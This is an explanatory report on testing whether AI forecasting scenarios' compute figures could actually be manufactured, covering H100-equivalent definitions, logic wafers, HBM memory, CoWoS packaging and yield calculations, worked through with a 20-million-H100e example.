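# Chips, packaging and memory: checking whether AI scenarios' compute could be manufactured

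## What the check does and how an AI chip is made

AI accelerators are chip packages for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Many forecasts of AI progress depend on how many accelerators the world, or one company, will own by some year. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a given mix of chips on a stated measure, normally peak operations per second. The H100 was the standard accelerator of 2024. If a scenario puts the world at 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, a reader can test it by asking whether factories could make that many.

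That figure comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the supplement on computing power to the scenario AI 2027. The most famous figure in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a cost, one trillion dollars for a cluster of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how many accelerators companies have already bought, and forecasters use its estimates.

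An AI scenario can be internally consistent and still need factories that will not exist. Its writer can make sure that revenue covers the data centres and that the data centres can hold the chips, yet get the number of chips by extending a growth rate. Production that doubles every year reaches 32 times its starting level after five years, and chipmakers would have to build the plants for it. Investors can commit billions quickly, but *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter from the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, gives five years as a rule of thumb for taking a fab (a chip factory) from concept to volume production. Dean splits chip output into wafers, packaging and memory, so a reader can test his forecast piece by piece. To do the same for a figure without that breakdown, a reader has to know what goes into an accelerator.

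### From blank wafer to finished accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, is a good example because Nvidia has described how it is made. *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025*, a transcript of an event at a Taiwanese trade fair, includes the narration of a film on the subject that chief executive Jensen Huang showed there. The chip starts as a blank silicon wafer, 300 mm across, at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Hundreds of processing steps, many of which print patterns with ultraviolet light, build up the transistors layer by layer. The result is a logic wafer, meaning one whose circuits compute rather than store data. Each generation of this manufacturing technology is called a process node. Blackwell uses a variant of TSMC's N5 node, and its successor, Rubin, uses N3. TSMC has about 90 percent of world capacity at these nodes, according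 to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a dataset on chip components.

Machines then test the wafer and cut it into dies, rectangular pieces of silicon that each carry one copy of the circuit. The yield is the share of dies that work. Epoch AI puts it at 50 to 85 percent for advanced nodes, with large dies at the low end because one defect ruins more silicon. AI dies are large, and a Blackwell package needs two working ones.

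Meanwhile, another company has to make the memory. An accelerator calculates so fast that ordinary memory chips on a circuit board cannot keep it supplied with data, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the computing dies. HBM is a vertical stack of DRAM dies, usually eight or twelve, on top of a base die. DRAM is the same basic technology as a computer's working memory. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Dean put SK hynix's 2025 market share at about 60 percent.

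Hsu (2025), of the market research firm TrendForce, describes the steps in order. The manufacturer etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper, so that power and signals can travel up the stack. It then forms solder bumps on the front of the wafer, mounts the wafer on a temporary carrier and grinds the back until the silicon is thin. After adding bumps to the back, it removes the carrier, stacks the dies and moulds them into a block. SK hynix forms the joints by heating the whole stack at once, while Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer in turn, which takes longer.

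Each extra layer in a memory stack adds a bond that can fail. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) calculates that if each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 92 percent of stacks with eight memory dies will work, and fewer than 90 percent of those with twelve. It adds that real losses are worse, because small misalignments that are harmless in a short stack accumulate in a tall one.

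Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS) is TSMC's method of joining logic dies and memory stacks in one package. A single stack of recent HBM needs more than a thousand separate connections to the processor next to it, and neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package base can carry wiring fine enough for this. CoWoS instead runs the connections through an interposer, a layer inside the package. In the original version of CoWoS, the interposer is a slab of silicon with wiring and no transistors.

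SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*, a 2023 analysis by a semiconductor research firm, describes that original version. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers. Machines set the good logic dies and memory stacks face down on it, and an oven melts the solder that joins them to the wafer ("chip on wafer"). Resin fills the gaps and encloses the dies. TSMC flips the assembly, grinds the interposer down to about a tenth of a millimetre, cuts the wafer into packages and solders each one to a substrate, the base that links the package to a circuit board ("on substrate"). Blackwell uses a newer variant, CoWoS-L, which Nvidia and TSMC developed for chips of its size. According to Nvidia's narration, one interposer wafer holds 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks, enough for sixteen accelerators.

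Outside packaging firms do some of this work, and Nvidia names SPIL and Amkor alongside TSMC. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2023 that such firms have to buy their interposers from a chip foundry, which is one reason foundries have tended to keep the process in-house. When a package fails, its working dies and memory are usually discarded too, so packaging losses increase the need for every other input.

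Finally, the Taiwanese company KYEC tests each Blackwell by running it in an oven at 125 degrees Celsius for several hours, and Foxconn mounts the chips that still work on circuit boards.

The table shows roughly when all this has to happen for an accelerator that ships at the end of December.

| Event | Who does it | Weeks before shipment | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wafers start | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 34 | early May |
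| Logic wafers start | TSMC | about 23 | late July |
| Logic wafers finish; testing and dicing follow (1–4 weeks) | TSMC | 10 (range 8–14) | late October |
| Dies and memory enter CoWoS; assembly and final test follow | TSMC, SPIL, Amkor, KYEC | 8 (range 6–10) | early November |

The lower two rows are Epoch AI's estimates. The upper two are sums and less certain, and either could easily be a month out. The logic wafer start is Epoch AI's ten weeks plus TechInsights' "quarter to make a chip". The memory wafer start adds a six-month production cycle, which TrendForce gave in 2024 as a minimum, according to the hardware news site TweakTown. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI places logic fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment, compared with ten in its methodology, which counts from the finished wafer.

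Even with that much uncertainty, the memory in an accelerator probably started production before its logic. A scenario's stock for December 2027 therefore depends on memory wafers that suppliers start by about May 2027, in plants already equipped by then.

### Why the scarcest input sets the number of chips

Suppose that in one year factories make enough logic dies for ten million accelerators, enough packaging for eight million and enough memory for six million. Only six million accelerators can ship. Doubling the output of logic wafers would not raise that number. A third more memory would raise it to eight million, and then packaging would be the limit and more memory would not help. The input that runs out first, called the binding input, determines how many chips can be made.

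This holds because a chip's design fixes how much of each input it needs. A computing die needs memory to supply its data, and extra memory can't do a missing die's arithmetic. For example, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), estimates that if TSMC moved a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips, they would yield the logic for about 0.7 million additional Rubin GPUs. Customers would then have to find the memory and packaging to go with them.

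The input that limits AI chip production has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory for the rest of 2025, after TSMC had expanded its CoWoS packaging lines. Logic wafers were easier to get in both years because phones and PCs used most of the advanced ones, and AI firms could outbid phone and PC makers for them. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues ranked N3 wafers among the biggest constraints, with memory close behind and packaging easing. They also explained that packaging capacity would not outgrow wafer supply, because TSMC has no reason to build CoWoS lines for wafers it cannot make.

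The easing did not last long for TSMC's customers. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as extremely tight (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By September, N3, the newer N2 node and CoWoS were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). In October, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030. Because all these inputs are short at once, increasing the supply of one allows few extra chips to be made before another limits production.

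The rule is somewhat flexible. Within one step, buyers can switch suppliers: Nvidia has used Amkor for packaging, and Google's and Amazon's chips use Intel's rival technology, EMIB, to varying degrees. Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, although Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit. Stockpiles also help for a while, since Nvidia buys memory ahead of need and a quarter of high output can use stock from the previous one. These options raise the supply of one input or shift it in time, but they don't let packaging substitute for memory.

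Over several years designers can change how much of each component a chip uses, so they could use less of whatever is scarce, but so far they have added memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and the B300, the upgraded Blackwell, has 288. Cutting memory would not change a chip's peak operations per second, and so its H100e count, but Patel and colleagues explain that without enough memory bandwidth much of the computing hardware sits idle.

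### The steps of the check

The check's main method comes from Epoch AI, which starts from chips that companies have sold, calculates the logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM used to make them, and compares the totals with world supply. This check starts instead from a scenario's compute for a future year, so the supply has to be forecast too.

Failing the check is strong evidence against a compute figure, but a figure that passes could still be unachievable, because the check assumes that power, buildings and all the smaller parts arrive on time. For example, on December 4, 2026, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom, which helps Google build its TPUs, was short of optical components and circuit boards, and that such shortages can hold back finished chips even when the silicon is ready.

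1. Fix the unit. Find out which measure the scenario's H100e rests on. Dean uses peak processing performance for most purposes but switches to memory bandwidth when he estimates how many copies of a model a company can run, and the same chips can give a different count on each measure. A figure in dollars or gigawatts needs converting first.

2. Turn the stock into a yearly flow. Scenarios usually state the compute stock, everything installed at a given date, while factories produce a compute flow, so much per year. If the stock doubles in a year, that year's production has to equal everything still running from all earlier years, plus replacements for whatever owners retire.

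3. Convert the flow into the three inputs. This means choosing a realistic mix of actual chips, then using die size, yield, packages per wafer and memory per chip to get logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and gigabytes of HBM.

4. Estimate the supply of each input in the months when the chips would use it, which the table above places well before the chips ship. Suppliers publish little of this directly. TSMC reports revenue by node but does not disclose its packaging capacity, so analysts' estimates fill the gap. For logic, the share that AI firms can take from other buyers matters as much as the total.

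5. Find the binding input by dividing need by supply for each of the three. The highest ratio marks the limit. A ratio of two means that the scenario needs twice what factories are on course to make.

6. Test the growth rate against history and lead times. A need far above today's output does not sink a scenario, because output grows. What matters is whether it has ever grown that fast, and whether companies could still order, build and fill the extra plants before the scenario's date. With five years from concept to volume production for a new fab, a scenario set two or three years ahead has to get nearly all its chips from fabs that already exist or are under construction.

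## Turning a scenario's compute into a number of chips

### Two definitions of the H100e

An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit number has eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them in the same time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated accelerator sales, uses this 8-bit speed to convert chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to run models, and that the major labs also train with them.

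Another definition uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from the US export controls on chips. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit width of those operations. If a chip can handle several widths, its TPP is the highest of these products. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

The two definitions usually agree, because a chip normally does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The B300 is an exception. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* gives a 4-bit rating of 720 quadrillion operations per second for a rack of 72 B200s, the original Blackwell, and 1,080 quadrillion for a rack of 72 B300s. That is 15,000 trillion per B300, which gives a TPP of 60,000, or 3.8 H100e. The 8-bit speed did not rise, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) groups the two chips together at 2.53 H100e.

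Eight million B300s are therefore about 20 million H100e on Epoch AI's measure and 30 million on TPP. Both counts are valid, but converting a scenario's TPP figure with an 8-bit ratio overstates the number of chips it needs by half.

### Chips, dies and gigawatts

In late 2025 Jensen Huang put Nvidia's Blackwell shipments at six million GPUs, not counting China. Epoch AI reads this as three million packages, because Huang was counting dies and each package holds two. Treating his figure as packages would double every later number in the check. Nvidia also sells a Blackwell "superchip", the GB200, which joins one ordinary processor to two Blackwell packages. A million superchips are two million packages, four million computing dies and about five million H100e. In Epoch AI's tables, though, "GB200" means a single package.

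Even a correct package count doesn't give the total computing power, because the average computing power per package keeps changing. Epoch AI's sales data for the third quarter of 2024 add up to about 2.25 million accelerators but only 1.36 million H100e, or 0.6 H100e each. Many of them were small TPUs, early Amazon chips or the H20, a slowed-down Nvidia chip for China. Two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in a quarter, worth 2 million H100e, or 2.5 each. A headline figure such as "20 million AI chips" is therefore ambiguous. The world owned roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, but 20 million Blackwell packages would be 50 million H100e.

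Power figures are harder to convert, because a gigawatt can refer to the chips alone, all the computing equipment or the whole site. An H100's rated power is 700 watts. Epoch AI puts each H100's share of server power at 1,275 watts and adds about 14 percent for other computing equipment, for a total of 1,450 watts. Cooling and electrical losses then multiply that by 1.1 to 1.7. One gigawatt can power 1.4 million H100s if it covers only the chips, 690,000 if it covers all computing equipment, and 400,000 to 630,000 if it covers the whole site.

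The chip generation also matters. By the same method, a B300 accounts for about 2,200 watts of computing-equipment power, so a gigawatt can power about 450,000 of them. Together they provide 1.1 million H100e, about 65 percent more than a gigawatt of H100s.

OpenAI put its capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 without specifying whether that meant computing equipment or whole sites. Epoch AI estimates about 1.74 million H100e if it meant computing equipment, and just over 1 million if it meant whole sites. Epoch AI thinks the first reading is much more likely, and supports it by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices, which gives 1.64 million.

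### A training run's FLOP and a fleet's FLOP per second

A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, one calculation on numbers of the sort AI models use. Scenario writers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a fleet by its FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the two are as different as distance and speed. This formula links them:

total FLOP = number of H100e × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

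Utilisation is the share of peak speed chips reach in practice, usually 35 to 50 percent for well-tuned work and sometimes much less. At 40 percent, one H100 does about 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run as of July 2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On these assumptions, 73,000 H100s could have done it in 100 days. With 16-bit numbers, each chip's peak speed halves, so the count doubles to 146,000. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100e and could do 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit work, twenty times Grok 4's total.

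Estimating a developer's fleet from one training run is less reliable. The formula gives only the chips used for that run, and the developer will also have had chips serving customers and running experiments. It also requires the length of the run, since a developer can use twice the chips for half the time. A scenario that states only the FLOP of its biggest model therefore gives a loose minimum for the fleet.

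### Why the H100e suits training better than inference

Epoch AI notes that its H100e conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit. Inference, the running of a finished model, is different because the model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each one the chips have to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory.

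*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models how the cost and speed of inference depend on memory bandwidth and the network between chips as well as on arithmetic. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how the ratio of arithmetic to memory that AI agents need varies widely, depending for example on whether the agent is chatting or operating a computer, so no fixed conversion rate between arithmetic and memory performance would work for every workload.

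Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch AI that covers memory and communication between chips as well as compute. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to chip sales. Capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks with many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. If both rates lasted two years, an H100e count based on 8-bit compute would understate the growth in inference capacity by a factor of about three.

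The gap can be far wider for a single pair of chips. Nvidia reports that in a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, each B300 in a 72-GPU rack served 57.5 AI agents at once, compared with 1.4 for an H200 (an H100 with more memory). That is a ratio of 41, while the ratio in H100e is about 2.5. Nvidia has an interest in the comparison, and the figures are for one service level, so 41 is not a general conversion rate. Still, a scenario writer who defined the unit by agents served would need about half a million B300s to match 20 million H200s, compared with eight million on Epoch AI's measure.

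The check can use the 8-bit measure even for a scenario about inference, provided that the scenario's own figure uses it too, because any unit will give the number of packages if the writer and the reader convert in the same way. A scenario that states only how many copies of a model will be running first needs a conversion based on memory. Some chips also have no HBM. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that designs such as Groq's build their memory into the processor, so a fleet of those would not use any of the HBM supply.

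### From a stock to a yearly flow

Once the unit is fixed, the number of chips that factories have to deliver in a year follows from the stock at either end of it:

flow = stock at the end of the year − stock at the start + chips retired during the year

So far, replacing retired chips adds little to the number of chips needed. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, and few chips are old enough to retire. Its data for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia and Google chips. Replacing all of them in a single year would take only a small part of current output.

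For later years, if deliveries grow by a factor g each year and chips last L years, each year's retirements are 1/gᴸ of that year's deliveries. With growth of 2.5 times a year and a four-year life, retirements are under 3 percent of deliveries. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year and stayed there, they would be 20 percent. The calculation therefore needs a retirement term for a scenario with a long plateau, but can usually omit it for one with a steep climb. Epoch AI also omits it, so its "stock" is a running total of chips delivered since 2022.

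Delays make more difference. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's chips are first used in a data centre between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold, with a median of about one quarter. With a one-quarter delay, the chips that enter service during a calendar year are those sold in the twelve months to the end of September. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, that is about a fifth fewer chips than are sold in the calendar year itself. If suppliers sold 20 million H100e in 2027, only about 16 million would enter service that year, or under 13 million with a two-quarter delay. For 20 million to enter service in 2027 with a one-quarter delay, suppliers would have to sell about 25 million that year.

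The delay also comes on top of the manufacturing time, so the memory wafers for a chip that first runs in December probably started production in January or February.

Companies do not always make clear at what point they count a chip. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI could not tell whether that meant delivered or working, or what date the count was for. It thinks such ambiguities might add an error of around 10 percent.

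### How much compute the world has and adds

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the best-known estimate of the world's stock in January 2026: more than 15 million H100e, requiring over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's Nvidia revenue data then ran only to October 2025, and its later figures suggest that the stock at the end of 2025 was larger. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100e by then, a little over 60 percent of the total, which implies a world stock of about 21 million. It also estimates that 3.4 million Blackwell packages made up about 40 percent of world supply at the end of 2025, which at 2.53 H100e each also implies about 21 million.

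According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025, and the compute installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. A stock that tripled to 21 million grew by 14 million during the year.

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy the first H100s, growth was about sixfold. If 2.5-fold growth continued through 2026, the year's additions would be about 35 million H100e and the stock would reach about 55 million in December. Both figures are extrapolations and could easily be off by 10 million. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked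 any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

Scenario writers often extend the growth of the stock, which has grown faster than additions, at 3.3 times a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI. The stock is the sum of past additions, so in the long run it cannot keep growing at that rate unless the growth of additions speeds up to match. Another year at 3.3 would take the stock from 21 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 69 million. That would require 48 million H100e of new chips, compared with the 35 million that the trend in additions allows, so the writer would have implicitly assumed nearly 40 percent more factory output.

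H100e also grows faster than factory work, because part of the growth comes from better chips. Measured in H100e, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips rose by about 65 percent.

All of these estimates are rough because companies seldom publish sales by chip. Most of Epoch AI's ranges extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the middle value. Epoch AI has also made large revisions. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36 percent after experts commented on the mix of TPU generations, and in March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. The estimates for Nvidia are the most certain, and they make up most of the total.

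### The running example: 20 million H100e in one year

Suppose a scenario requires suppliers to deliver 20 million H100e in one year, on the 8-bit measure. That is more than the roughly 14 million delivered in 2025 and probably less than 2026 output. Dean's AI 2027 forecast implies more per year, but 20 million is a convenient example, and the manufacturing requirements scale in proportion.

If all of the chips are B300s, 20 million divided by 2.53 gives 7.9 million packages, or about 8 million. The 2.53 figure is for Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which is how Nvidia sells most of them. Epoch AI notes that the rack versions are rated about 10 percent higher than the same GPUs sold separately, so the count would be 8.7 million with separate B300s. Under the TPP definition, it would be 5.3 million.

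Other chips change the count far more.

| Chip | H100e per package (8-bit) | Packages for 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 30 million |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 22 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 20 million |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 8.7 million |
| Nvidia B300 (in racks) | 2.53 | 7.9 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 8 | about 2.5 million |

The ratio for Rubin is the least certain in the table. It comes from the specification Nvidia announced in 2025, 1.2 quintillion 8-bit operations per second for a rack of 72 packages. With Rubin, the scenario would need less than a third as many packages as with B300s. The wafers and memory needed would not fall in the same proportion, because both depend on what goes into each package.

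A real year's output is a mixture of chips, so the number of packages is the sum of each chip's compute divided by its own H100e per package. Suppose that Rubin supplies 10 million of the 20 million H100e, B300s supply 6 million and TPU v7s supply 4 million. These would need 1.25 million, 2.4 million and 1.7 million packages, or about 5.4 million in all. Averaging the ratios first, weighted by each chip's share of the compute, gives 5.2 H100e per package and only 3.8 million packages, almost 30 percent too few.

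The rest of the example uses B300s, because Blackwell is the generation that Nvidia and Epoch AI have documented best. The example's 8 million packages contain 16 million computing dies. Once installed, the packages would need about 17.5 gigawatts for computing equipment alone.

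## From chips to logic wafers

To turn a number of packages into logic wafers, multiply it by the dies in each package, then divide by the number of dies per wafer that end up in a working accelerator:

logic wafers = packages × dies per package ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Epoch AI uses the same formula. The number of dies per package is public. An H100 has one computing die, and a Blackwell or Rubin package has two. The other terms are estimates because TSMC and Nvidia keep their yields secret.

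### How many dies fit on a wafer

A lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle it can print at once, called the reticle limit, is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm² (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025, *CATCH*). Nvidia describes the B300, a Blackwell chip, as two reticle-sized dies. Epoch AI puts Blackwell dies at about 800 mm² each.

A 300 mm wafer has room for 88 dies of that size by area alone, but dies are rectangular and wafers are round. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses a common approximation for what is left:

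dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which is roughly the number of dies that the edge would cut through. The outermost ring of a wafer is also unusable. Epoch AI allows 3 mm for it, which reduces d to 294 mm. For an 800 mm² die, the result is 85 − 23 = 62 dies.

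Edge losses waste a much larger share of the wafer when dies are large. By the same calculation, 613 dies of 100 mm², about the size of a phone processor, fit on a wafer and cover 87 percent of it, while the 62 large dies cover 70 percent.

The approximation is slightly low for large dies. A grid of 26 by 31 mm dies fits 68 on the wafer. If Blackwell's dies are instead at the 858 mm² limit, the formula gives 57. A reasonable range is 57 to 68, and the running example uses 62.

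### Why large dies yield less

Manufacturing leaves small defects scattered over every wafer, and a large die is more likely to contain one. A standard formula for the share of dies without a fatal defect, which both Graening and colleagues and *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* use, is

yield = (1 + A × D₀ ÷ α)^(−α)

D₀ is the defect density, in defects per square centimetre, so A × D₀ is the average number of defects on a die. The number α describes how much the defects cluster, and a lower α means more clustering. Clustering raises the yield because five defects on the same die ruin one die instead of five.

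With a defect density of 0.07 per cm² and an α of 3, an 8 cm² die has 0.56 defects on average and a yield of 60 percent, while a 1 cm² die has a yield of 93 percent. Raising α from 1 to 8 lowers the large die's yield only from 64 to 58 percent.

According to the analyst's blog xpu.pub, if Blackwell's two 860 mm² dies had a yield of 45 percent, replacing them with four 440 mm² dies would raise the yield to 64 percent. But Nvidia would then have to connect four dies in each package, and signals travel more slowly between dies than within one.

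The defect density is harder to estimate. For the N5 family, Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* takes a density of 0.05 to 0.06 defects per cm² from a TSMC chart, for six quarters after mass production began. At those densities, 64 to 69 percent of 800 mm² dies would have no fatal defect. Epoch AI's cost model for the B200 uses die yields of 40 percent (low), 60 percent (middle) and 70 percent (high), which correspond to densities of about 0.13, 0.07 and 0.05. The low case therefore assumes more than twice the defect density in TSMC's chart, which looks pessimistic for a process that has been in production since 2020.

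It would be less pessimistic for a new node. Defect density falls as a node matures, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, and it falls faster when TSMC makes more wafers and a wider variety of products, because engineers find the faults sooner. The check should assume a low yield for any scenario that relies on chips from a node in its first year of production.

The defaults in ready-made cost tools need checking. Graening and colleagues use a default of 0.5 defects per square centimetre on every node, about ten times the N5 figure. With that default, a Blackwell-sized die would have a yield of about 15 percent, even after their allowance for parts of the die where a defect does no harm, and the check would overestimate the number of wafers needed by a factor of four.

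Yields may also be better than the formula implies, because designers put spare circuits on large dies and switch off the faulty ones. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calls the resulting share of usable dies the effective yield, as opposed to the yield of perfect dies. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a 762 mm² Nvidia graphics die. A wafer holds 68 whole dies, of which 47 are perfect. The best-known graphics card that uses this die needs only 21,760 of the die's 24,576 cores, so Tom's Hardware assumes that Nvidia can sell 55 of the 68 dies, or 81 percent, for that card.

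Accelerators may not reach that figure. Nvidia does not disclose how much spare circuitry a Blackwell die has, and some dies without defects still fail because they run too slowly or use too much power. But a yield of 80 percent is possible, and Epoch AI's range for advanced nodes in general goes up to 85 percent.

### Packaging yield and the running example

The formula includes packaging yield because a failed package wastes its two good dies. Epoch AI's B200 model uses a range of 65 to 95 percent for Blackwell's packaging yield. According to Epoch's later methodology, a design change fixed the worst of the early problems by late 2024 and yields improved through 2025, but they remained below the 95 to 99 percent of the older CoWoS process. A central estimate of 90 percent seems fair for chips made now.

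The running example needs 8 million B300s. At a packaging yield of 90 percent, TSMC and its partners have to start 8.9 million packages, which need 17.8 million good dies. At a die yield of 60 percent, TSMC has to print 29.6 million dies. At 62 dies per wafer, that takes about 478,000 wafers, or 40,000 a month.

The table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at their middle values, except in the last row.

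| Term | Low value | Wafers needed | High value | Wafers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 40% | 717,000 | 70% | 410,000 |
| Packaging yield | 65% | 662,000 | 95% | 453,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 57 | 520,000 | 68 | 436,000 |
| Both yields together | 40% and 65% | 993,000 | 70% and 95% | 388,000 |

Die yield is the largest source of uncertainty in the wafer estimate because outsiders know the least about it. A 10 percent improvement in any of the formula's three terms would save the same number of wafers. If spare circuits raised the die yield to 80 percent, the need would fall to 358,000 wafers.

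The bottom left figure, nearly a million wafers, is hard to believe for a B300 in 2026 because it combines a defect density typical of a young process with packaging problems that TSMC had mostly solved by the end of 2024. The plausible cases range from about 360,000 to 720,000 wafers. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 2.4 million N5-family wafers worldwide in 2025, so the middle case would take about a fifth of that year's output.

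### Which node the wafers come from

A chip design is specific to one node. If N3 lines are full and N5 lines are idle, Nvidia can't have TSMC make Rubin on the idle lines without redesigning it. So wafers must be counted separately for each node. AI companies are now moving from one node to another at about the same time, and Chiam and colleagues list most of these moves.

| Accelerator | Node family of the computing dies |
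|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, B200, B300 | N5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3 |
| Google TPU v7 | N3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3 |
| AMD MI350X | N3 |
| AMD MI400 | N2, with N3 for other dies in the package |

Measured in H100e, Rubin seems to need far fewer wafers than the B300. Both chips have two reticle-sized dies, so at the middle yields one wafer makes about 17 of either, but each Rubin is worth about 8 H100e, compared with 2.53 for a B300. The running example's 20 million H100e would take only 150,000 N3 wafers if made as Rubins.

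Chiam and colleagues' figures are much less favourable. They estimate that a quarter of 2026's smartphone wafers, about 109,000, could make 0.7 million extra Rubins or 1.5 million TPU v7s, which is roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, 20 million H100e would need about 390,000 N3 wafers, a small saving over the 478,000 N5 wafers needed for B300s.

Suppose a scenario calls for 80 million H100e in one year, all of it from 10 million Rubins. At Chiam and colleagues' rate, those would take about 1.6 million N3 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 1.4 million N3 wafers in 2025, so the scenario would need more than that year's entire output, leaving none for phones, laptops or anyone else's accelerators. A reader who compared the need with the combined output of N5 and N3, 3.8 million wafers, would find that it takes 41 percent and might accept the scenario.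 At the formula's middle yields, the need falls to 600,000 wafers, which is 16 percent of the combined output but 42 percent of N3.

### The chips around the accelerator

Part of the gap between 17 Rubins per wafer and 6 probably comes from silicon that most audits leave out. Epoch AI's component estimates, for example, cover the accelerator but not the ordinary processors (CPUs) that manage it or the chips that connect it to other accelerators. Chiam and colleagues include these chips in their estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026.

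Nvidia sells Rubin in racks. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists 72 GPU packages, 36 Vera CPUs and 36 NVLink 6 switch chips per rack, or one CPU and one switch chip for every two GPUs. Vera's main die is reticle-sized and uses a 3 nm process. It has 91 cores, 88 of them in use; the spares improve yield.

The size of the switch is less certain. If it is between 400 and 800 mm², half a switch is equivalent to 0.25 to 0.5 of a reticle-sized die. With the half CPU, that makes 0.75 to 1 extra die per GPU, on top of the GPU's own two. At the middle die yield, the extra dies need 35 to 45 percent as many wafers as the GPU does. (The share is slightly lower than the silicon area suggests because a failed GPU package doesn't destroy a CPU or a switch.)

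This estimate leaves out several other chips. Each Rubin package also contains two small dies for communicating with other chips, and Nvidia has doubled the number of network adapters to two per GPU. The links between racks need switches and signal processors, some of which are also made on N3. Each of these probably adds less than the CPU does, but together they could push the total past 50 percent.

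Counting the CPU and the switch lowers the middle estimate from 17 Rubins per wafer to about 12. If the die yield is also 40 percent and the packaging yield 80 percent, as they might be early in a new design's life, the estimate falls to about 7, close to Chiam and colleagues' figure. They may have counted differently, but these ordinary assumptions could explain their figure, which is probably a safer guide than 17 for Rubin's first year.

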